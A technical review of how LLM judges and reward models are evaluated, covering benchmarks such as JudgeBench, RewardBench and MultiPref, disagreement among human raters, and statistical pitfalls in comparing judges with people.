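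*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová et al., 2026) tested whether LLM judges should compare long conversations or score them separately. It used CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations in which strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then answered a survey about how the conversation went. The correct answer is therefore the conversation whose participants were happier with it, rather than the one an outside rater preferred.

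An easy test paired each of the 91 most successful conversations with each of the 35 least successful. A harder one used 1,000 pairs drawn from the whole collection, whose success scores differed by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often judges picked the more successful conversation from its transcript, using the best prompt for each judge:

| Judge | Easy pairs, scored separately | Easy pairs, compared | Harder pairs, scored separately | Harder pairs, compared |
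|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 73.4% | 50.0% | 63.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 94.3% | 55.0% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 71.4% | 80.0% | 59.8% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.3% | 91.0% | 62.8% | 64.8% |
| Always choose the longer transcript | 83.2% | 83.2% | 61.3% | 61.3% |

Züfle and colleagues conclude that comparison has no clear advantage and suffers from position bias. This holds for the two smaller models, which chose whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time, but the two larger ones did slightly better when they compared transcripts. The problem may therefore lie more in small models' ability to handle two long texts than in comparison itself. On the harder pairs, no judge did much better than a rule that only counts words.

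They also released 200 phone-style conversations in which a caller books or changes a flight with one of four AI voice systems or a human agent. Raters compared the conversations in pairs, giving 1,606 judgements on 397 pairs. Individual raters agreed with the majority of the others 84.2% of the time on which agent handled the task better, and 86.7% on which sounded more human. The best judges reached only 64.7% and 67.2%, while always choosing the shorter call scored 65.0% and 60.4%. Raters tended to prefer shorter calls here because a good booking agent finishes quickly, but longer conversations in the first dataset because strangers who enjoy a chat keep talking. A judge that had learned to favour longer conversations would therefore do well on the first dataset and badly on this one.

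The samples are small for such a varied subject. Tang and colleagues' 300 pairs give each judge's accuracy a margin of error of about five points. The voice test, which covers only flights, had 260 pairs for task handling and 299 for sounding human after Züfle and colleagues removed ties. The 3,185 easy CANDOR pairs come from just 126 conversations. HUMAINE is far larger, but its conversations are not public. Tang and colleagues used judge models from early 2025 or before, and Züfle and colleagues used open models with at most 30 billion parameters, so the judges' low scores may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

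It also remains unclear whether judges become less accurate as conversations get longer. Testing this would require collecting human comparisons at different lengths while keeping the difference in quality the same, which none of these studies does.

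## Test sets with a fixed right answer for the judge

Zhou and colleagues labeled PRMB's pairs according to how they built them, not by a vote. Several widely used test sets for judges are labeled similarly, at least in part. Their creators decide in advance which response is right, for example because it follows the instruction or reaches the correct answer, and then count how often a judge picks it.

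One reason to use a fixed right answer is that a perfect judge should then score 100%. When the answer comes from human votes, disagreement between raters limits how well any judge can score. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark for reward models, noted that this disagreement capped accuracy on older preference data at 60% to 70%.

### How a judge is marked

Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher, by any margin.

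An LLM judge usually reads both responses at once, so researchers test it in both orders to allow for position bias. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu et al., 2023) averages the judge's accuracy over the two orders. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) marks the judge wrong if its two verdicts conflict. A judge that always picks the first response scores 50% with averaging and 0% on JudgeBench, while a judge that guesses at random each time scores 50% and 25%. A judge can therefore score below 50% on JudgeBench and still do better than guessing, although the paper uses 50% as its baseline.

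The strict rule also makes reward models look better than LLM judges, because a reward model's scores do not depend on the order of the responses. Skywork trained both a reward model and an LLM judge from Llama 3.1 8B. On JudgeBench, the reward model scored 62.3% and the judge scored 53.4%. But the judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 18.9% of pairs, and with half credit for those it would have scored 62.9%.

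### LLMBar: which response follows the instruction

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar, a set of 419 single-turn pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other does not. They took 100 "natural" pairs from existing preference data and checked each one, rewriting or discarding those with no objective winner. In one discarded pair, the instruction was to write a question with a yes-or-no answer. The responses were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?", and the first was originally labeled as better.

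The other 319 pairs are "adversarial", meaning that the wrong response tends to look better. For 134 of them, Zeng and colleagues found a similar instruction and used a good response to it as the wrong response. One prompt asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The right response is "96", while the wrong one explains the general formula. For the remaining pairs, GPT-4 wrote a misleading instruction or response, or the researchers wrote the pair by hand.

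The researchers then ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each pair in both orders and dropped most of the pairs for which a majority of the eight verdicts were right. This filter makes the test harder, but it also partly explains ChatGPT's accuracy of about 32% on the remaining pairs.

To validate the labels, two members of the team who had not created the pairs judged 80 of them and agreed on 75, or 94%. Zeng and colleagues contrast this with 63% agreement between people on MT-Bench. That figure includes ties, which LLMBar does not allow, so MT-Bench's 81% agreement without ties is the fairer comparison.

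With a simple prompt, GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of natural pairs and 73.1% of adversarial ones. Its adversarial score rose to 82.8% when the prompt told it to prioritise the instruction and it wrote its own answer and a list of criteria before judging. Asking it to explain its reasoning first did not help as much, because the explanations often favoured the more polished response. In *VERA* (2026), small, specially trained judges with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters scored 65.0% and 70.2% on the adversarial pairs, well below GPT-4's best result from 2023.

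### JudgeBench: which response is correct

JudgeBench uses difficult questions with known answers, such as college-level exam questions and programming contest problems. GPT-4o answered each question several times. Tan and colleagues kept the questions it got right on only some attempts, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both, they look alike, and their average lengths are almost identical (562 and 561 tokens).

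The main set has 350 pairs, of which 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding. A second set has 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both sets use single questions, not conversations.

The labels come from answer keys and programs, not from human raters. Simple programs sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its format. For example, one response chose the right option, I, but wrote it as "IIIIi" instead of the required "IIIII". Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini check the answers too, and dropped any response on which it disagreed with the program.

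Because the label depends on the final result, a lucky guess can be labeled better than a response that reasons well until a mistake near the end, especially on multiple-choice questions.

GPT-4o scored only 56.6% when judging pairs of its own answers. This task puts a model at a disadvantage because it often cannot recognise its own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own. A judge's overall accuracy was close to its accuracy when answering the same questions directly. In a later version of the paper, OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 80.9%.

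Scores have since risen further. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), Kimi-K3 scored as high as 93.5%. The paper's percentages fit a test of 154 pairs rather than the full 350, so it may have used only the knowledge questions. If so, the improvement is larger than it first appears, because o3-mini had scored 67.5% on those questions.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2: several kinds of right answer

RewardBench combines 2,985 pairs from many sources in four sections:

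- Chat (358 pairs) mostly sets strong models against weak ones, or MT-Bench answers with high ratings against answers with low ratings.
- Chat Hard (456) consists of all 419 LLMBar pairs and 37 closer MT-Bench pairs.
- Safety (740) tests whether the judge prefers refusals to dangerous answers, and helpful answers to harmless questions that only sound dangerous.
- Reasoning (1,431) sets correct mathematics and code against versions with errors.

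People verified the chosen and rejected responses. A fifth section, counted at half weight, adds about 17,200 pairs from older preference data. These include 6,192 items from Anthropic, which are the benchmark's only multi-turn conversations.

The best reward model in Lambert and colleagues' paper scored 89.0% overall. Tan and colleagues later reported scores of up to 97% on the reasoning pairs and suspected that some reward models had been trained on the same data.

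*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench from several of the same researchers. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished messages from real chatbot users. In most of the test, the judge must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

| Domain | Prompts | The right response | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
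| Factuality | 475 | Has no factual errors | Two LLMs had to agree, with spot checks by people |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Meets a constraint, such as ending every sentence with an emoji | A program and a manual check |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | A majority vote among answers and a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or helps as the rules require | GPT-4o with written rules and a manual check |
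| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | A manual check of the method, not of every item |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several correct answers, such as any colour of the rainbow | A manual check |

Nobody checked every label in the factuality and focus domains, which contain just over half the prompts. These two domains account for only a third of the score because all six domains count equally.

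Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The four-way choice explains part of this drop because, as in PRMB's harder version, the judge has to get several comparisons right instead of one.

The best score in the paper's revised version was 84.1%, from a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists the same score for that model. In *JudgeProfile*, the general models Kimi-K3 and Gemma 4 31B reached about 94%. Small score differences between papers mean little because the papers do not all use the same items. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the ties domain and sets aside another 500 prompts for developing its method.

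### Preference Proxy Evaluations: votes and correctness side by side

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which keeps the two kinds of label in separate parts. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model with a reward model.

The preference part has 16,038 Arena comparisons between 20 leading models, with votes from 6,120 people in more than 121 languages. Each comparison has only one vote, so agreement between people can't be measured and used as a ceiling for the judges. Excluding ties, GPT-4o matched 67.7% of the votes, and a combined group of judges matched 68.6%.

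The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from a single model, which a program marks right or wrong. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, partly to exclude lucky guesses. The best reward model picked the correct response in 69% of pairs, and Claude 3.5 in 68%. A baseline that favours longer responses scored 46% overall and 31% on coding, both worse than chance.

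Researchers still use both parts, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

### When a vote and a correctness label disagree

One LLMBar prompt asks what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. One response reads, in full, "There was an independence referendum." The other is a paragraph about Catalonia's location, language, economy and independence movement that never mentions the referendum. LLMBar labels the short response as better. No user vote exists for this pair, but someone who did not know the answer could easily vote for the paragraph because it looks more informative. A judge that chose the paragraph would match that person's vote but be incorrect under LLMBar's label.

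Human voters sometimes prefer inaccurate responses. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations and found that two users had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed accurate replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda.

Tan and colleagues propose a fixed order for settling such conflicts. A response should first follow the instruction, then be correct, and only then suit the reader's taste. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is better than "1+1=2" because it at least tries to answer. This order makes sense for questions with a known answer. *Search Arena* (2025) collected votes on models that search the web. Many of its questions have no known answer, and it does not treat the preferred response as objectively correct.

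Some fixed labels also reflect a policy rather than a fact. In one RewardBench 2 prompt, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun. The response labeled correct is a refusal, and the other three are guides. The user would probably have voted for one of the guides. Neither choice is a mistake, since the user wants help and the benchmark's designers want a cautious model.

### What filtering removes

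Dropping doubtful pairs makes the labels more reliable but the test less like ordinary use. Tan and colleagues started with 1,400 exam questions for JudgeBench's knowledge category, and GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to only 347 of them. A judge's score on the pairs they kept is weak evidence of how often it would be wrong on an average exam question.

Ordinary chats also contain fewer checkable facts. Most of the 50 conversations in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* were about recommendations, feelings or general questions, and the researchers found only 12 responses with factual claims. A judge could therefore score well on JudgeBench and still be bad at choosing between two sympathetic replies.

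Arena votes cover these requests, but many of the labels mean almost nothing. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 135,634 votes from 2025 and found more than 1,000 on prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". The answers often hardly differed, yet voters named a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset. Such pairs would have been left out of LLMBar.

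### Does a high score predict better results?

Developers use a reward model to select the best of several responses or to train another model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questioned whether a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs predicts how well it performs in these uses.

Frick and colleagues directly tested how well nine reward models work for training. Each reward model scored 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they trained a copy of Llama to prefer the response with the highest score over one with a lower score. Arena visitors compared the trained copies with one another and with untrained models, casting 12,190 votes. Training with the best reward model raised Llama's rating from 1,178 to 1,216 points, which implies a win rate of about 55% against the untrained version. Four of the nine copies were rated slightly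 below the original, though within the margin of error.

Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked the 20 models in PPE had almost no correlation with the results. Brocai and Becker's advice to test a judge on its ranking of models therefore may not apply to reward models, probably because training depends on individual comparisons. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results, but Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that did well on it, so there was little variation in scores to relate to the results.

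With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also tried many measures, so the best one will look good partly by luck. The outcome they were predicting also came from Arena votes, which favours a test made of Arena votes. When they controlled the Arena scores for style, accuracy on votes became slightly less predictive, while the correctness measures were unaffected.

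Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the results. Because the models ranged from weak to strong, the correlation shows that the benchmark can separate good models from bad ones, but not necessarily that it can separate the best few from each other. *RM-Bench* (2024) found a similar link for code and mathematics.

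The source of the labels can affect how well a test predicts selection results. *Cheems* (2025) compared 26 Chinese reward models and found that its human-labelled test predicted selection results better than RewardBench or the same test with GPT-4o's labels. This held even though GPT-4o judged the results in two of the three tasks.

RewardBench 2 was a much weaker guide to training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same small model. Those with scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good results. Some with higher scores did worse because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Accuracy counts every error equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some reward errors do not harm training, which may be one reason for the weak link. Malik and colleagues advise developers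 to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the published reward model.

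## When human raters disagree with one another

Test sets with a fixed right answer avoid disagreement between raters, but most open-ended questions have no such answer. Studying the disagreement requires several independent votes on each pair and a record of who cast them. Chatbot Arena has one vote per comparison, and MT-Bench rarely has more than two. MultiPref, a preference dataset from 2024, has four per comparison.

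### Two experts and two crowdworkers

MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models to 5,323 prompts. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts had a graduate degree in the prompt's subject. It gives the total number of raters as 227, while *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives 189. With either count, each rater judged roughly 200 pairs on average.

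Raters compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and overall. For the overall verdict, they could call a tie or mark one answer as slightly or clearly better. About 26% of the verdicts were ties.

Miranda and colleagues introduced MultiPref in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024) to study which pairs people should label and which an LLM can label. They judged this by the performance of reward models trained on the labels. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity. A likely reason is that LLMs already label the easy pairs well, while both LLMs and people are unreliable on the hardest ones.

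Zhang and colleagues found that the four raters often disagreed. In 39% of pairs, at least one rater preferred the first answer and at least one preferred the second, even after the researchers left out pairs where every preference was slight. In 11%, one rater found the first answer clearly better and another found the second clearly better. Weighted kappa between raters was only 0.268.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that even the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs. Chance agreement is about 36%, given how often raters chose each side or called a tie, so the experts' kappa is only about 0.21. Jha doesn't report the crowdworkers' overall agreement rate, but they agreed with each other on about 55% of the pairs on which the experts agreed. Those pairs are probably easier than average, so the crowdworkers' overall rate was probably a little lower and close to the experts'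 rate.

### Do experts and crowdworkers want different things?

Jha compared experts with crowdworkers on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

These figures do not show that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. Suppose all four raters come from one population in which 80% of people prefer the same answer on every pair. Two raters will sometimes both choose the popular answer while the other two both choose the unpopular one. Among pairs where each group agrees internally, this happens

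2 × 0.8² × 0.2² / (0.8² + 0.2²)² ≈ 11%

of the time, slightly more than the 9.2% that Jha observed. One way to separate expertise from chance would be to regroup the raters, with one expert and one crowdworker on each side. If opposite verdicts became clearly rarer, expertise would explain some of the original difference. Jha does not report such a test.

The result also depends on how a group's verdict is decided when its two raters disagree. If every split counts as a tie, the groups choose opposite winners on only 2.5% of all pairs. Jha first used a rule that gives a split between A and B to A, and under that rule the same votes produce opposite winners on 29.8% of pairs. With two raters per group, about half of the experts' "majority" labels are decided by a rule for handling splits.

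Experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order, but partly by luck. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed a model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and one pair of neighbouring models was only 0.8 points apart. Jha calculates that such a switch would reorder at least two models 28% of the time on a six-model leaderboard, 86% of the time with ten models, and almost always with twenty. The calculation assumes evenly spaced models and uses only six models to estimate the effect of switching. Many of the swaps would be between models that are practically tied.

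Jha then asked whether LLM judges sided with one group. Three open models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, all agreed more with the crowdworkers:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

The table covers only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Over all pairs, the gaps shrink to between two and four points, and for two of the judges the gap is within the margin of error. The cause is unclear, since the judges may have learned crowdworkers' tastes from their training data, as Jha suggests, but any judge would also match the crowdworkers more often if the crowdworkers' labels were slightly less noisy. The choice of raters matters less here than the order of the answers, because swapping the answers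 reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs.

### Taste, unclear requests and mistakes

Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair. In MultiPref, length was the most common cause, at 38% of the sampled pairs. In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the models answered in 356 and 53 words. Unclear requests, formatting, and differences between two ways of refusing each appeared in 20% of pairs, and errors in 14%.

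Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects people's preferences rather than mistakes. The examples are convincing, but the percentages are weaker evidence because the researchers coded only disputed pairs. Answers often differ in length when raters agree, too, and without knowing how often, readers can't tell how much length contributes to the disagreement.

An LLM judge named a winner about as often when raters disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they broadly agreed on one (73.1%), so its verdicts did not show which pairs were disputed. It named a winner less often (42.6%) when most raters had called a tie, which suggests it could partly detect that two answers were equally good. Always naming the popular answer is appropriate if the aim is to predict the majority, but it hides the minority's preference and can favour one reasonable policy over another. When one answer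 complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, and raters disagreed about which was better, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

Ordinary reward models did no better than chance at detecting disputed pairs of answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained one to predict each answer's average score and how widely people's scores for it would vary. A pair looks disputed if the averages are close and the variation is large. Given one disputed and one undisputed pair, this model would identify the disputed one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. It predicted individual preferences as well as an ordinary reward model did.

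People also disagree about how an answer does on each criterion, before they weigh the criteria against each other. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, used MultiPref's separate verdicts on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness to predict each person's overall choice. Under their rule, an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Across 2,707 choices, the rule contradicted the person's choice 0.6% of the time when applied to that person's own criterion scores, and 28.8% of the time when applied to the average scores of the other three raters. The gap was similar when they used one other rater's scores instead of the average.

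The 0.6% figure may exaggerate how carefully people reason from criteria to a verdict, because someone who likes an answer overall may rate it higher on every criterion, as HUMAINE's participants apparently did. The 28.8% figure is more informative for LLM judges, because a judge can follow a rubric perfectly and still disagree with a person if it rates truthfulness or helpfulness differently.

Many rubrics also leave out how to weigh one criterion against another. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a user asks how to get to campus. One answer names two options and mentions their cost, while the other picks a single option and stays under 12 words. Each meets two of the four criteria, so the winner depends on weights missing from the rubric. When weights were missing, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol still chose a winner in 176 of 400 tests with conflicting criteria, and 119 of those verdicts included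 no explanation of how it had weighed the criteria.

Telling the judge model to withhold a verdict when criteria conflict stopped it from naming a winner in such cases on artificial tasks, but not always on real answers. Pan and colleagues found 23 MultiPref pairs on which all four raters saw the same conflict between criteria. Given this instruction, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 tests on these pairs. In all 16, it followed the instruction but did not detect the conflict.

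### Two panels that are each consistent

Two studies from November 2026 examine disagreement when people score each text separately instead of comparing pairs. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) uses SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The judges were six sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, and the table gives results for the largest. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

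| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The same judge looks useful or worthless depending on whether its scores are compared with those of experts or crowdworkers. From the smallest judge model to the largest, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05. The experts' average scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did, so a weak judge does not explain the low correlation with crowdworkers.

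Researchers often correct such correlations for noise in the human scores. They estimate the panel's reliability, meaning how closely its average would match that of another panel of the same kind, and divide the observed correlation by its square root. For coherence, the reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers:

experts: 0.568 / √0.79 ≈ 0.64

crowdworkers: 0.030 / √0.83 ≈ 0.03

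The correction hardly changes the second figure because the crowdworkers agreed with one another. Reliability measures whether raters agree, and they can agree about something other than what the benchmark is meant to measure. A researcher with only the crowdworkers' scores would see a reliable panel and conclude that the judge was useless.

Narayanan suggests checking how much of the variation in scores depends on which system wrote the summary, since a benchmark for ranking systems needs scores that differ between systems. The system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', no more than expected by chance. The article being summarized explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

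This leaves most of the variation in the crowdworkers' average scores unexplained, and rater noise accounts for only about 17% of it. The crowdworkers apparently agreed on something about individual summaries that neither the experts' scores nor the judge's reflected. They may have valued something different, but the same pattern would appear if their scores had been matched to the wrong summaries of the same article. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing each panel's published internal agreement, but such a mix-up would not change that agreement. SummEval had already reported a near-zero correlation between the panels in 2021, so any mix-up would have to date from the original release.

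Even if the data are correct, the result does not show that crowdworkers are worse raters, because the two groups followed different procedures. The experts scored the summaries twice and could see one another's scores the second time, while the crowdworkers scored them once, anonymously. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, rose from 0.41 in the experts' first round to 0.71 in their second. The crowdworkers reached 0.49, higher than the experts' first round. Narayanan also tested only one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt design. In machine translation, Freitag and colleagues found in 2021 that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently, but those groups also followed different rating procedures.

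### Putting a person in the judge's place

In the second study, He and colleagues tested whether judges that seem to outperform people really do. They used three sets of human scores: 1,163 code summaries with three raters each, 400 commit messages (notes explaining a change to a program) with six, and 124 pieces of code rated for readability by nine. Earlier researchers had merged each item's scores into a single label, and He and colleagues used the median as that label.

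Take the commit messages, which the six raters scored from 0 to 4 on how well they explained the reason for the change. He and colleagues called a message disputed if the scores differed by at least two points, which was true of half of them. On these messages, alpha was 0.63 between GPT-4 and the pooled label, but only 0.40 among the raters. GPT-4 therefore seemed far better than a person. He and colleagues then made the comparison fairer in several ways:

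| How they compared GPT-4 with people on disputed messages | GPT-4's lead in alpha |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 against the pooled label, people against one another | 0.24 |
| Each person also against a pooled label, from the other five raters | 0.06 |
| The same, but three raters select the disputed messages and the other three provide the scores | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 and people both against individual raters | 0.07 |

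Only the first and last leads were statistically significant. A further check excluded the held-out person from selecting the disputed messages and compared both that person and GPT-4 with the same five-rater label. The person led by 0.04, which could be chance.

The first step removes the advantage of a pooled label. The same advantage exists with pairs. Suppose that on every pair each person has an 80% chance of choosing the popular answer, and that a judge behaves exactly like one more person. Two people agree 68% of the time. But the majority of three people is the popular answer 89.6% of the time, so the judge agrees with that majority

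0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 ≈ 74%

of the time. It appears six points better than people although it is identical to them. A held-out person scored against the same majority would also reach 74%.

A second problem arises when researchers select items because people disagreed on them. If a researcher keeps only the pairs on which two raters chose different answers, those raters agree with each other 0% of the time. Any third rater must agree with exactly one of them on each pair and therefore scores 50%. A coin flip would also score 50%, so it would appear to beat human agreement by 50 points.

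He and colleagues found this effect on disputed code summaries. When judging how completely the summaries covered the code, GPT-4-turbo beat the matched human baseline by 0.43 in both Java and Python. They then put a held-out human rater in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. The held-out rater led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 under the same conditions, so its original lead was not evidence of superhuman judgement.

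Over all items, people led the original judges in all nine comparisons, clearly in all but two. Newer models did not consistently close the gap:

| Task | Held-out person | Best judge in the original study | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, coverage | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Python summaries, coverage | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
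| Java summaries, conciseness | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages, why it changed | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

These low scores may reflect how the models used the scale more than how well they understood the texts. A judge that scores every text one point lower than people do will have a low alpha, even if it ranks the texts in the same order. He and colleagues also reused the prompts with which the original studies had identified the best older judges. Pairwise verdicts would not penalise a uniformly strict judge, so the human lead over these models might be smaller on pairs.

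For researchers who need a single number, He and colleagues propose a score called human-ceiling agreement. It is 0 for a judge that scores at random and 1 for one that is as close to individual raters as they are to one another. It weights each item by how much closer the raters' scores are to one another than random scores would be. An item on which raters agree no better than chance therefore carries no weight, and the disputed half of the commit messages carries only 17% of the weight in the "why" score. This weighting reduces noise but makes the score a poor measure of how a judge handles disputed items.

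### When more than one verdict is defensible

Averaging more votes reduces noise, but it cannot produce a single right answer where none exists. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Rating indeterminacy means that a rater could reasonably defend more than one verdict on the same item. Narayanan describes their work as dealing with the difference between making raters choose one answer and letting them mark every answer they find acceptable.

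The two methods can give very different pictures of the same votes. Suppose seven of ten people choose the short answer about necklaces and three choose the long one. All ten may have thought either choice reasonable and picked one only because they had to, or seven may have firmly rejected the long answer and three the short one. If a judge picks the long answer, everyone can accept that choice in the first case, but most people reject it in the second. The votes are 7 to 3 in both cases, so the votes alone can't show which one is true.

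A tie button lets raters record that two answers are equally good, but not that they slightly prefer the short answer and still think preferring the long one is reasonable. MultiPref's "slightly better" option comes closer to capturing this, though it measures how strongly raters prefer an answer rather than which other verdicts they would accept.

In *Beyond Correlation* (2025), Elangovan et al. recommend grouping items by how certain the human raters were and reporting a judge's agreement separately for each group. An overall average can hide the fact that a judge does well on clear items and badly on disputed ones. They also found that on uncertain items a judge can agree with the majority more closely than people agree with one another. He et al. accept the recommendation but note that the pooled label is still treated as the truth within each group, so they added the held-out person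 and the checks on selection.

Separating disputed items from agreed ones also requires enough raters per item. If 80% of people prefer the same answer, four randomly chosen raters will all agree 41% of the time. Many of the pairs with unanimous votes in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, would probably show disagreement with twenty.

### When judges agree with each other more than with people

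Researchers sometimes treat agreement between several LLM judges as a sign that their verdicts are right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, using answers in Indian languages. One dataset had 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight languages, each scored by three people and five LLM judges. The table shows the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

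| Quality | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The high agreement between judges does not by itself indicate a problem. Two judges that always chose the answer most people preferred would agree with each other every time, but would disagree with the people who preferred the other one.

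More worryingly, the judges agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. A judge that followed the popular view would agree with people more than they agree with each other. On linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, the judges apparently shared a standard that people did not. The gap was smaller for task quality, which has requirements that a rater can check. On untied MT-Bench votes, GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also agreed with each other more than with people, but they agreed with people at least as often as people agreed with each other, so that result does not raise the same concern.

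Mukherjee and colleagues also found, in pairwise verdicts, that LLM judges agreed with each other more than with humans. On 2,430 pairs of answers to medical questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, the average kappa was 0.445 between two LLM judges and 0.128 between a judge and the human label. The dataset merges its human raters' verdicts into one label, so there is no rate of agreement between humans for comparison. The low agreement between judges and humans could reflect a standard that only the judges share, unreliable human labels, or both.

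Adding judges reduces only the errors that they do not share. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges and one held-out person with the average of the other two people. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation was about 0.25 for a single judge, 0.38 for the average of all five, and 0.43 for the held-out person. Each extra judge helped less than the one before, and the correlation would level off at about 0.40 even with an unlimited number of similar judges. On task quality, two judges were enough to exceed the held-out person's correlation.

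The level for an unlimited number of judges is extrapolated from five. For hallucinations it is 0.43, compared with 0.44 for a person, and this difference is too small to support the claim that no number of judges could match one person. But the reason given for the levelling off is sound. If every judge prefers formal language and people do not, averaging fifty judges will produce a very steady preference for formal language.

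### What this means for pairwise labels

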